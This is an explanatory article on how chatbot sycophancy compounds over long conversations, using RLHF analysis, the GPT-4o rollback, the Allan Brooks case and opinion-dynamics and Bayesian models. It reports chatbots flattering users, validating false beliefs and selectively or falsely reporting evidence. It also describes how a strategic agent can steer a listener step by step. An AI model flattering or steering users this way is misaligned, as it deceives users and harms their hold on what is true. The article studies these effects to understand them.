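# How small agreement biases compound across long human-AI conversations

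## What does it mean for an agreement bias to compound?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence supports. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply to it, and a reply's agreement bias is the size of the sycophantic tendency in that reply. The bias is usually small, such as a little unearned praise or a shaky premise that goes unchallenged. But each reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one, and the user reads it before writing the next message. Over hundreds of turns, the small biases might simply add up, or they might make later biases larger.

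*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces how the definition of sycophancy has changed, from Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do anything to please you in the short term, through the finding of Perez and colleagues in 2022 that language models repeat back a user's preferred answer, to the now popular definition of Sharma and colleagues, under which a sycophantic model puts the user's beliefs ahead of the truth. That last definition misses many small cases, since a reply can flatter without saying anything false. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) count a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply moved towards it; and that move reduced accuracy, scrutiny of the premise or correction that the user needed. Warmth alone does not count, and neither does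 warranted updating, where the model changes its position because the user gave a good reason. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items so far, and its last condition leaves annotators plenty of room to disagree.

The bias can be slight, as in this invented example. A user tells a chatbot that her manager left her off a meeting invitation, and asks whether he wants her out of the team. A careful reply would point out that managers often forget invitations. The chatbot instead says that her concern makes sense and that she might keep an eye on things. The next day she reports that she has kept an eye on things and that he answered her curtly in the corridor. The chatbot says she is perceptive to notice a pattern. In her third message, she says that, given the pattern, she reread his emails and found two that seem cold. The chatbot replies that the emails fit what she has described.

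None of these replies is false, and each would probably rate as low on Li and colleagues' severity scale, the level for soft framing and tone. But she watched her manager because the first reply suggested it, and she searched his emails because the second reply had turned two incidents into a pattern, so by the third turn the chatbot is agreeing with a premise that it supplied.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

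After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A second program, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer ones that side with the user, the reward model can learn that preference, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to side with users.

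In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate that light training changes how often a model endorses a user's false belief by roughly β × p(1 − p) × Δ. p is the share of replies that endorsed the belief before training, Δ is the average reward of endorsing replies minus that of correcting ones, and β is the strength of the training. If p is 0.2 and βΔ is 0.25, the share rises from 20% to about 24%. If a model nearly always corrected the user before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the share barely changes.

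Shapira and colleagues tested how often Δ is positive in practice. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correction did on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more agreeable on some questions and less so on others, which is one reason to expect the bias in any single reply to be modest and hard to spot.

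In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Trials with a small number of users had looked good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A click on one reply cannot capture an effect that appears only over many replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how interactions evolve over time.

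### Three kinds of drift

Reports of chatbots and users "drifting" together conflate three effects. The chatbot's stated position can move towards the user's, which is mirroring. The user's belief can change. The two can also amplify each other, when a change in the chatbot's replies shifts the user's belief and that shift then changes the replies further.

Mirroring and belief change can occur separately. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both in an experiment with 266 people on controversial topics. The chatbot's stance moved towards the participants', while the participants' own stances barely changed. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe the opposite case, in which an assistant supplies examples chosen to fit whatever hypothesis the user has just stated. The user grows more confident,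 even though the assistant need never change its own position.

Mutual amplification requires influence in both directions. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce, calls it "bidirectional belief amplification", in which the chatbot validates a belief, the user states it more firmly, and the firmer statement influences the next reply. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) quantifies this loop by its feedback gain, which measures how strongly a change in the user's belief returns to the user through the chatbot's replies. The gain is the product of how far the chatbot echoes the user and how far the user responds to the flattery. If the chatbot echoes half of the user's leaning and the user takes on a fifth of what comes back, the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Because the factors multiply, the loop is weak whenever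 either factor is near zero, even if the other is high.

A user's certainty and a chatbot's agreement can both rise without each reinforcing the other. The user might grow more certain for private reasons while the chatbot only follows. To distinguish these cases, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model to donated chat logs that separates four pathways: the chatbot's influence on the user, the user's influence on the chatbot, and each party's influence on its own later messages. The chatbot influences itself because its earlier replies stay in the conversation and it tends to remain consistent with them, so it may go on endorsing an idea after the user has stopped pushing it.

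### Probability and log-odds

Comparing small pushes across a long conversation requires a scale on which they add up. Percentages work poorly for this, so most of the models use log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
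| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

Negative values mirror these, so −2 is 12%. The scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add. If a fact is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it adds ln 3, or about 1.1, whatever the person believed before. Two such facts take someone from 0 to 2.2, which is 90%. The scale also makes it easier to see changes in belief that look small in percentages. Going from 3 to 4 log-odds only moves someone from 95% to 98%, but it takes the same weight of evidence as going from 0 to 1 (50% to 73%), and undoing either step takes that same weight on the other side.

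A reply should shift a user's log-odds only to the extent that it provides independent evidence. If a chatbot restates the user's own opinion in better prose, the user has learned nothing new, and the shift should be zero. Batista and Griffiths call an update on evidence selected to fit the user's view "circular", because the hypothesis helped to generate the data that now seem to support it. The harm in a sycophantic reply is the difference between how far it shifts the user's log-odds and how far its evidence warrants shifting them.

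Researchers use the log-odds scale to measure different things. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, positive log-odds mean that the user leans towards the delusional reading of events. Mehta and colleagues model the log-odds that a given message endorses a delusion, which describes the text and only indirectly reflects belief.

### Compounding, addition and a single early shift

An agreement bias compounds when its effect at turn t changes what happens at turn t+1. If the earlier reply had been more neutral, the next message or reply would have influenced the conversation differently. This definition doesn't depend on how far the user's views shift in total, and a large shift can occur without any compounding.

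Suppose three users start at 0.5 log-odds, or 62%, on some false claim. The first defers to the chatbot's first reply, moves up by 1.0 and never changes again. The second receives a constant push of 0.05 on every turn. The third receives a push equal to a tenth of their current log-odds, which is the feedback gain of 0.1 worked out above, so their first push is also 0.05.

| After turn | Single early shift | Addition | Compounding |
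|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (82%) | 0.55 (63%) | 0.55 (63%) |
| 10 | 1.5 (82%) | 1.0 (73%) | 1.3 (79%) |
| 20 | 1.5 (82%) | 1.5 (82%) | 3.4 (97%) |
| 30 | 1.5 (82%) | 2.0 (88%) | 8.7 (99.98%) |

After one turn, nobody could tell addition from compounding. After twenty, the user who shifted sharply at the start and the user who shifted gradually hold exactly the same position, so a questionnaire before and after the conversation would not distinguish them either. Replacing the first reply with a neutral one, and leaving everything else alone, does reveal the difference. In the additive conversation, the user ends turn 20 lower by 0.05, the size of the missing push. In the compounding conversation, the user ends about 0.31 lower, about six times the missing push, because every later push has shrunk as well.

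Compounding does not always lead to runaway growth. A user who tires of praise may discount each compliment more heavily than the last, so early flattery weakens the effect of later flattery. Mehta and colleagues describe a related condition that depends on timing. If the influence of one delusional message lasts until the next, the influences stack; if it fades sooner, the system tends to damp itself. Stacking alone only adds the remaining influence of earlier messages to that of new ones. It becomes compounding when the raised total makes further delusional messages more likely. No real belief follows the last column of the table for long, because people also sleep, read and talk to their friends.

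### The case of Allan Brooks

The question became pressing in 2025, when newspapers began reporting on people who had come to believe false things during long chatbot conversations. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto with no history of mental illness, gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's investigation. Over 21 days and about 300 hours that May, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He came to believe that he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments and communications, and he wrote to the US National Security Agency to warn it. The mathematician Terence Tao examined the formulas and programs and was not convinced.

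Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with an ordinary question about pi. When he remarked that current methods took a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the thought "incredibly insightful". In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) counts only 36 messages between the question about pi and the reply "You've just pierced the veil." Around midnight, eight hours in, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". He would ask for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. On 24 May, he put a neutral version of the question to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance of such a discovery as "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and he stopped believing he had made one.

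In a small test, New York Times reporters gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they took over. Gemini therefore rejected the theory when it was presented on its own but played along when it followed earlier encouragement, as one would expect if earlier turns alter later ones. This evidence is thin because the excerpts held fewer than 20 messages each and came from one man's chats, and the Gemini that Brooks consulted may have been a different version.

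The case also does not settle what caused what. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, but his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, said that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress. Brooks is suing the company.

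The press often calls such episodes "AI psychosis". Nielsen and Osler (2026) object in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the label lumps together conditions that psychiatrists keep apart, and that it can turn fairly mundane beliefs into a disorder. The term "delusional spiral" carries no diagnosis. It means growing confidence in a false belief over a conversation, fed by the exchange itself. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a perfectly rational user, cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support group. These are only the known cases from an unknown number of long conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how common spirals are.

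### What an opinion dynamics model is

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how beliefs change when parties repeatedly influence one another. *Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) lists three things any such model needs: a format for opinions, an environment in which the parties interact, and a "fusion rule" by which each party combines what it hears with what it already believes. The field developed through the study of groups of people, but a chatbot conversation can be modeled as a group of two who speak alternately, with the opinion represented as one log-odds figure for one claim. The interesting disagreements are about the fusion rule.

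An important part of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes, is that every party has a fixed innate opinion as well as the opinion it expresses. A susceptibility between 0 and 1 sets how much others influence it. At 0 the party never moves from its innate opinion, and at 1 the innate opinion has no influence. In between, the innate opinion acts as an anchor that keeps pulling the party back, whatever the other says. A user's anchor might be old convictions or a sceptical brother, and a chatbot's might be whatever its training has fixed about the topic.

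Representing each party's belief as a single number leaves a lot out. Nielsen and Osler worry less about particular false beliefs than about what they call "existential drift", a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and shared. A log-odds figure for one claim would not capture that. But given a fusion rule and a starting point, the model predicts a belief for every later turn, and those predictions can be wrong. The simplest rule is averaging, in which each party moves some fraction of the way towards the other's last stated position on each turn.

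## When does a small bias fade, level off or grow?

Averaging is the oldest fusion rule in opinion dynamics. The social psychologist John French proposed it in 1956 and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974, so it is usually called the DeGroot model. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, French wanted to measure social power, the share of a group's final opinion that comes from each member's initial one, while DeGroot wanted a simple way for experts to combine their probability estimates.

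Under this rule, each party's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including its own. The weights cannot be negative, and each party's weights sum to one. For a user with log-odds u and a chatbot with log-odds b, that gives

new u = (1 − a) × u + a × b

new b = (1 − c) × b + c × u

where a is the fraction of the gap that the user closes on each turn and c is the fraction that the chatbot closes. The gap shrinks by a + c of its size each turn, and the two end up at the same opinion, (c × first u + a × first b) / (a + c).

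Suppose the user starts out 88% confident in a false claim (log-odds of 2) and the chatbot starts at 50% (log-odds of 0). Each turn, the user closes 10% of the log-odds gap between them and the chatbot closes 40%. The gap halves every turn, and they converge on log-odds of 1.6, or 83%. The user's first opinion gets 80% of the weight in the final one because the chatbot moves four times as far each turn. Whether the claim is true has no effect on the result.

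The direction of movement in this rule is realistic. *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that compares discussions among people with discussions among language models playing people, found that people tend to move towards their partner's stance in both public posts and private opinions. The models moved the same way, but more strongly than people did. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between chatbots and their users. In French's terms, the user has most of the social power.

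### Adding a pull to the initial opinion

The DeGroot model has an obvious flaw, which is that nearly everyone ends up agreeing. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added the innate opinion described above. If each party listens only to the other and to its own innate opinion, the two-party version is

new u = s × b + (1 − s) × first u

new b = k × u + (1 − k) × first b

where s and k are the susceptibilities of the user and the chatbot.

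The user again starts at 2 and the chatbot at 0, and the user's susceptibility is 0.5. If the chatbot's susceptibility is 0.8, the user settles at 1.67 (84%) and the chatbot at 1.33 (79%). If the chatbot's susceptibility is 0.2, the user settles at 1.11 (75%) and the chatbot at 0.22 (56%). The less susceptible chatbot helps this user more, although neither persuades her fully. Even a chatbot that never moved from 0 would only bring her down to 1 (73%), because her anchor keeps pulling her back toward her starting point.

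According to Friedkin and a colleague, cited in *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025), this model is the only framework of its kind backed by a sustained series of experiments on human subjects. Those experiments involved groups of people, though, and a chatbot's anchor may work quite differently from a person's.

### Mirroring delays correction

Neither model so far gives the evidence a role of its own. Suppose now that the evidence on a claim stands at 0, and that the chatbot always states a mix of the evidence and the user's current view. If m is the user's share of the mix, the chatbot states m × u. The user still closes 10% of the gap per turn, so

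new u = 0.9 × u + 0.1 × m × u = (1 − 0.1 × (1 − m)) × u

With no mirroring, m is 0 and the user keeps 90% of her error each turn. With 90% mirroring, she keeps 99% of it.

| Mirroring | Error kept per turn | Turns to halve the error | Belief after 30 turns, from 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 7 | 52% |
| 50% | 95% | 14 | 61% |
| 90% | 99% | 69 | 81% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 138 | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | never | 88% |

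The halving time is proportional to 1 / (1 − m), so it rises fastest when mirroring is close to 100%. Going from 90% to 95% mirroring doubles the halving time, just as going from 0% to 50% does. A developer who measured only how often the chatbot sided with the user might think 90% and 95% were nearly the same.

The delay can be harmful. After 30 turns with an accurate chatbot, the user has almost entirely dropped the false claim, but with the 90% mirror she is still 81% confident in it and may act on it. Her confidence never rises above the 88% she started with, however. Mirroring withholds a correction but does not, by itself, make anyone more extreme.

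### Why averaging cannot escalate

That last result would have been the same with any weights, because in any averaging model every opinion stays between the lowest and highest starting opinions. This is known as the convex hull bound, after the mathematical term for that range.

When each party's next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions, the range of opinions can shrink or stay the same but never widen. To see why, let M be the highest current opinion. None of the opinions being averaged exceeds M, so replacing them all with M cannot lower the average. Because the weights sum to one, the new average is exactly M, so nobody's next opinion can exceed M. The same argument shows that nobody's next opinion can fall below the lowest current one, and it applies on every turn.

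The Friedkin–Johnsen model also mixes in the initial opinions, but these lie inside the starting range by definition, so the bound still holds. In the mirroring example, the evidence counts as one more starting opinion, fixed at 0. The weights can change from turn to turn, as long as they stay non-negative and sum to one. The bound holds in both log-odds and probability, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability.

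Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, used similar mathematics to prove that repeated averaging of opinions never increases the total disagreement across a network, however strongly its members favour like-minded company. Such company is therefore not enough to push someone to an extreme, although it is a common explanation of polarisation. The same should apply to an agreeable chatbot.

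If neither Allan Brooks nor ChatGPT began with anything like the belief Brooks ended up with, no averaging model can explain how he reached it, whatever the weights or the length of the conversation, so some other mechanism must have been involved.

### Four ways out of the starting range

Positions can move outside their starting range only if a mechanism introduces a position from outside that range or replaces the average with a sum. This can happen in at least four ways in a chatbot conversation.

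The chatbot can state a more extreme position than the user's own. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018) studied a similar effect in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*. Their model has one user, whose opinion lies between −1 and 1, and one news recommender, which can show only articles at −1 or +1. After each article, the user's new opinion is an average of the article's position, her current opinion and her initial one. She clicks more often on articles on her side, and the recommender mostly shows whichever side has earned the higher click rate. Because every article is more extreme than she is, averaging makes her opinion more extreme.

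As an invented example, suppose a user's opinion starts at 0.1, and her next opinion is always 10% initial opinion, 80% current opinion and 10% new article. Once the recommender has settled on her side and shows it 95% of the time, her opinion hovers around 0.5. If it shows the other side 25% of the time instead of 5%, her opinion hovers around 0.3, but she clicks on about 58% of the articles instead of 73%. Rossi and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations, where more randomness moderated opinions but reduced clicks. A chatbot can reinforce a user's opinion more subtly, by restating a hedged suspicion without the hedge, as in the example of the manager.

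The user can also count the chatbot's agreement as new evidence, adding it to her belief instead of averaging the two. In the feedback gain example worked out earlier, the chatbot echoes half of the user's leaning and she takes on a fifth of what comes back. If she averages, she moves a fifth of the way from her log-odds to the chatbot's, which are half as large, so hers shrink by a tenth. If she instead adds a fifth of the chatbot's log-odds to her own, the same reply makes hers grow by a tenth.

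When two experts have independently examined a claim and both lean towards it, a listener is right to add their evidence together and become more confident than either expert alone. The mistake is to count an AI's repetition of the user's own view as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths stress that a user can make this kind of mistake without any confirmation bias or motivated reasoning.

Selecting evidence has a similar effect. Suppose ten independent facts bear on a claim, five for and five against, each worth 0.4 log-odds. Someone who starts at 50% stays there after hearing all ten, but reaches 2 log-odds, or 88%, after hearing only the five in favour, even though all five are true. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot picks, on each round, the report that most raises the user's confidence in what she has just said, whether or not the report is true. It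 has no goal of leading her to a particular conclusion, so any certainty she reaches emerges from the exchange.

Users can do some of the selecting themselves. People tend to accept evidence that suits them and scrutinise evidence that doesn't, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Dandekar and colleagues added it to the averaging model as a bias parameter, which is 0 for someone who weighs everything evenly. In a fixed environment, if a person's bias is below 1, the log-odds of their opinion settle at the log-odds of their sources divided by (1 − bias). For example, a person with a bias of 0.5 whose sources are 60% in favour ends up 69% in favour. With a bias above 1, there is no stable middle position, and the person drifts to one extreme depending on where they began.

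The fourth way is an anchor outside the starting range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a language model exchange medical diagnoses over several rounds. In some model families, the probability given to the correct disease often rose above the highest starting estimate, which should not be possible under the convex hull bound. They attribute this to a hidden anchor, an opinion from the model's training that its first answer does not reveal. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found that including a similar pull greatly improved their fits to discussions among language models.

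In the diagnosis task, leaving the range helped, because the copies became surer of the right answer. An anchor in the wrong place would make beliefs less accurate. If a user and a chatbot both start at 0.5 log-odds (62%), but the chatbot has an anchor at 2 (88%) and the user has none, both drift up to 88% and stop there. An outside anchor widens the range but still limits the drift, whereas a user's belief has no upper limit if she keeps adding echoes to it.

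### Why users keep listening to a chatbot that stays close

Exaggeration works only if the user takes the exaggerated position seriously. Bounded-confidence models include this condition by having each party average only with opinions within a certain distance of its own. The two classic versions, which *Opinion Dynamics* describes, differ mainly in who meets whom. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two randomly chosen parties meet and move towards each other if they are close enough. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone averages at once over everybody within range. Suppose a user at 2 log-odds ignores anything more than 1.5 away. A chatbot that states the evidence, at 0, is out of range and has no effect on her. A chatbot that mirrors 90% of her view states 1.8, which is well within range, and it stays within range because it moves when she does.

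A chatbot that stays within a listener's range has a steady influence that a blunt critic lacks. In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) added a strategic agent to the model that can state any opinion on each round. They proved that, away from the ends of the opinion scale, such an agent can eventually bring every listener to a chosen target. With eleven listeners, the best sequence of statements is so hard to compute that they could not establish the optimum for seven, eight or nine rounds. With one listener, the best strategy is simply to state an opinion at the edge of her range, wait for her to move, and repeat.

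If the user starts at 2 log-odds and closes 10% of each gap, a chatbot that always stays 1.5 above her adds 0.15 per turn and brings her to 5 log-odds, or 99.3%, in twenty turns. A chatbot that always stays 1.5 below her brings her close enough to be influenced by the evidence in four turns. In this model, a chatbot that starts near the user's view and leads her back in small steps may therefore succeed where a flat contradiction fails. This depends on people having such a cut-off in conversations with chatbots, and the value of 1.5 is only an assumption.

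### A hundred turns of small effects

Most of these effects fit into a single equation:

new u = (1 + g − r) × u + p

Here p is a constant push, such as the same unearned praise on every turn. The return rate r is the fraction of the lean that fades each turn because the user checks a source, talks to a friend or cools off. The feedback gain g is the fraction of the lean that comes back to the user through the chatbot's replies. Nobody has measured these rates, so the table follows four users for 100 turns using values invented for illustration.

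| Turn | Push of 0.05 | Push of 0.05, 5% return | 3% growth | 3% decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| 25 | 78% | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 71% | 51% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 73% | 98% | 50% |

Without any return, 100 pushes of 0.05 add up to 5 log-odds. With a 5% return, the same push levels off at 1 log-odds, where the return removes the 0.05 that each push adds. The last two users start with a lean of 0.2 log-odds and receive no constant push. For one, g exceeds r by 0.03, so the lean grows by 3% a turn and reaches a probability of 98% after 100 turns. For the other, r exceeds g by 0.03, so the lean shrinks by 3% a turn and almost disappears.

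The ranking of the columns changes over time. At turn 50, the user whose belief is about to level off is still slightly ahead of the one whose belief is self-reinforcing, and the user under a constant push is far ahead of both. The self-reinforcing belief doesn't overtake the constantly pushed one until about turn 113, so a test of 25 or 50 turns would make the self-reinforcing chatbot look like the milder problem.

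A belief that levels off can still end up far from what the evidence supports. When the return rate r is larger than the feedback gain g, the belief settles at p / (r − g), where p is the push. With a push of 0.05 and a 5% return rate, the final level is 73% without feedback, 92% with a gain of 0.03 and 99.3% with a gain of 0.04.

Language models themselves show some evidence of levelling off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tracked how far three open-weight models drifted from their instructions over several turns. In one task, the models had to keep to a format despite increasingly insistent requests to abandon it; in others, they played customers with a fixed goal. The researchers measured drift by how much each model's word-by-word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's. The drift fluctuated around a fairly steady level instead of continuing to grow, and reminding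 the models of their goal generally lowered it. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues plotted each change in drift against the drift just before it. A downward slope means that drift tends to fall after it has been large, which corresponds to a return rate in the equation above. But random noise alone also produces such a slope, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The conversations were also short, with eight turns in the formatting task. Most importantly, the levelling off was in a model's attention to its instructions, and a user's belief might behave differently.

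### The sign of a small difference

Two chatbots that seem almost identical can have opposite effects, with one making a user's lean grow and the other making it shrink. The earlier user, who closes 10% of the gap on each turn, might start with a claim at 55%. Her lean grows by 3% a turn if the chatbot always states 130% of her log-odds, and shrinks by 3% a turn if it always states 70%. On the first turn, the first chatbot puts the claim at 56.5% and the second puts it at 53.5%. Few people would notice that difference in conversation, and after one turn it has moved her by 0.15 percentage points up or down. After 100 turns, she is at 98% with the first chatbot and 50% with the second.

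The chatbot that exaggerates enlarges whatever lean a user brings, for or against the claim, so a user who starts at 45% goes down to 2%. Two people with nearly the same view could end up certain of opposite conclusions.

A constant rate is a simplification, because the gain may change as the flattery or the belief gets stronger. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* uses a nonlinear model in which sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial view only beyond a critical threshold. Even in the linear case, the outcome of a long conversation depends on whether g − r is above or below zero, and estimates from a few turns will rarely be precise enough to tell.

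Averaging across users can also hide whether a bias fades or grows. Suppose that users' leans grow by a net 3% per turn for half of a chatbot's users and shrink by a net 3% for the rest. In a short experiment, these changes cancel out and the average belief barely moves. After 100 turns, half of the users who started at 55% have lost their lean and the other half are at 98%. Jiang and colleagues found that people's stances hardly changed, which could mean that the chatbot was harmless to everyone or only on average.

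## Can a perfectly rational user be led into a false belief?

In the averaging and adding models, the modeller decides how far each reply moves the user, whereas Bayesian models derive this from the evidence. A Bayesian user reasons without vanity or wishful thinking. She follows Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Chandra and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead such a user into a delusional spiral, though how often depends mostly on what she assumes about the chatbot.

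### One round of the conversation

The conversation concerns a single yes-or-no question. In the paper's example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. She starts at 50%. Each round corresponds to one turn and has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
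2. The bot privately draws two facts, which work like the day's headlines. One might be a study that did or did not find a link to autism, and the other a child who had a severe reaction or only a sore arm. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it does so sycophantically, choosing whatever report most raises her belief in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two facts at random.
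4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate π is the share of replies that pander to the user. Chandra and colleagues take a rough figure of 50–70% for leading models from an earlier benchmark, though probably no benchmark measures π itself.

The simulations included two kinds of bot. The fabricating bot can misreport a fact, so it can always tell the user something agreeable. The factual bot can only choose between true facts, so if both contradict the user, it still has to report one of them.

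There are also two kinds of user. The naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot picks its reports, but not π, how often this bot does so. She first treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revises her estimate of π along with her belief about vaccines.

For each pairing of user and bot, Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user's confidence in the false claim ever reached 99%.

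| User | Bot | Where spirals exceed the rate for an impartial bot | As π rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | From π = 0.1 | Climbs to 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | From π = 0.1 | Climbs, but less steeply |
| Informed | Fabricating | From π = 0.1 to 0.5 | Falls from about 0.6 |
| Informed | Factual | From π = 0.2 | Climbs, and exceeds the rate for the fabricating bot |

Both informed users fared much better than the naive ones. Chandra and colleagues report that this pattern depends little on the exact settings. A user who starts closer to the truth spirals less often in every pairing, but the pairings still compare in the same way.

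A fabricating bot gives the user false information and fits that information to the user. To separate these two harms, Chandra and colleagues added a bot that fabricates at random, regardless of what the user has said. It also caused spirals among naive users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. The difference comes from feedback, because a sycophantic falsehood makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion that the bot will then support. A random falsehood doesn't make the next one more likely to point the same way.

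In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds and measured the user's belief at the end. With the fabricating bot, 44.5% of naive users finished at least 99% sure of the false claim at π = 0.8, and 50.6% at π = 1.

### How far one reply moves the naive user

The naive user believes that each reply is a randomly chosen fact. Such a fact is 1.5 times as likely to support a claim if the claim is true (3/5) as if it is false (2/5). Each reply therefore multiplies her odds on the claim by 1.5 if it supports the claim, and divides them by 1.5 if it doesn't. If she starts at even odds and sees eleven more replies for a false claim than against it, her odds on that claim reach 86 to 1, or 98.9%. A difference of twelve brings them to 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which counts as a catastrophic spiral.

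Whether she tends to stay there depends on the average reply. The thresholds that follow are calculated from the paper's settings. Suppose that she is almost certain of the false claim, so she states it every time. An impartial reply supports her with probability 2/5 and contradicts her with probability 3/5, which on average moves her a fifth of a step back towards the truth. A sycophantic reply from the fabricating bot always moves her one full step further into error. Her average movement into error per round, in steps, is

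π − (1 − π)/5 = (6π − 1)/5

This is positive only if π is above 1/6, so a firmly held false belief sustains itself when a fabricating bot panders in more than one reply in six.

The factual bot has less room. Both of its facts contradict her with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 9/25, and it can support her in the other 16/25 of cases. A sycophantic reply then moves her 7/25 of a step into error on average, so the total is

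π × 7/25 − (1 − π)/5 = (12π − 5)/25

and the threshold rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

A user who is less sure of the false belief sometimes states the true claim, and the bot then supports that claim instead. So even above these thresholds, the average reply strengthens the false belief only once that belief is strong enough.

| Sycophancy rate π | Break-even belief, fabricating bot | Break-even belief, factual bot |
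|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 90% | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |

A user who is exactly 50% confident in the truth states each opinion equally often, so the factual bot's selections favour the truth as often as the falsehood. On average, they move her towards the truth as fast as an impartial bot would, whatever the value of π. The factual bot becomes harmful only once she starts to lean towards the falsehood.

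A rate of 0.1 did measurable harm in the simulation, even though it is below the thresholds, because the simulation counts any crossing of 99% within 100 rounds, even if the user later recovers. Below the threshold, the average reply still moves her back towards the truth, but more weakly than an impartial bot's would, so a run of misleading replies is more likely to carry her to twelve steps before other replies bring her back.

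The same settings determine the size of this effect. In an endless conversation, a naive user would have a 0.8% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the false belief with an impartial bot. At π = 0.1, the chance is 1.3% with the factual bot and 3.3% with the fabricating one. The limit of 100 rounds lowers all three somewhat. At π = 0.8, the same calculation gives 44% for the fabricating bot, which agrees with Konigsberg's simulation.

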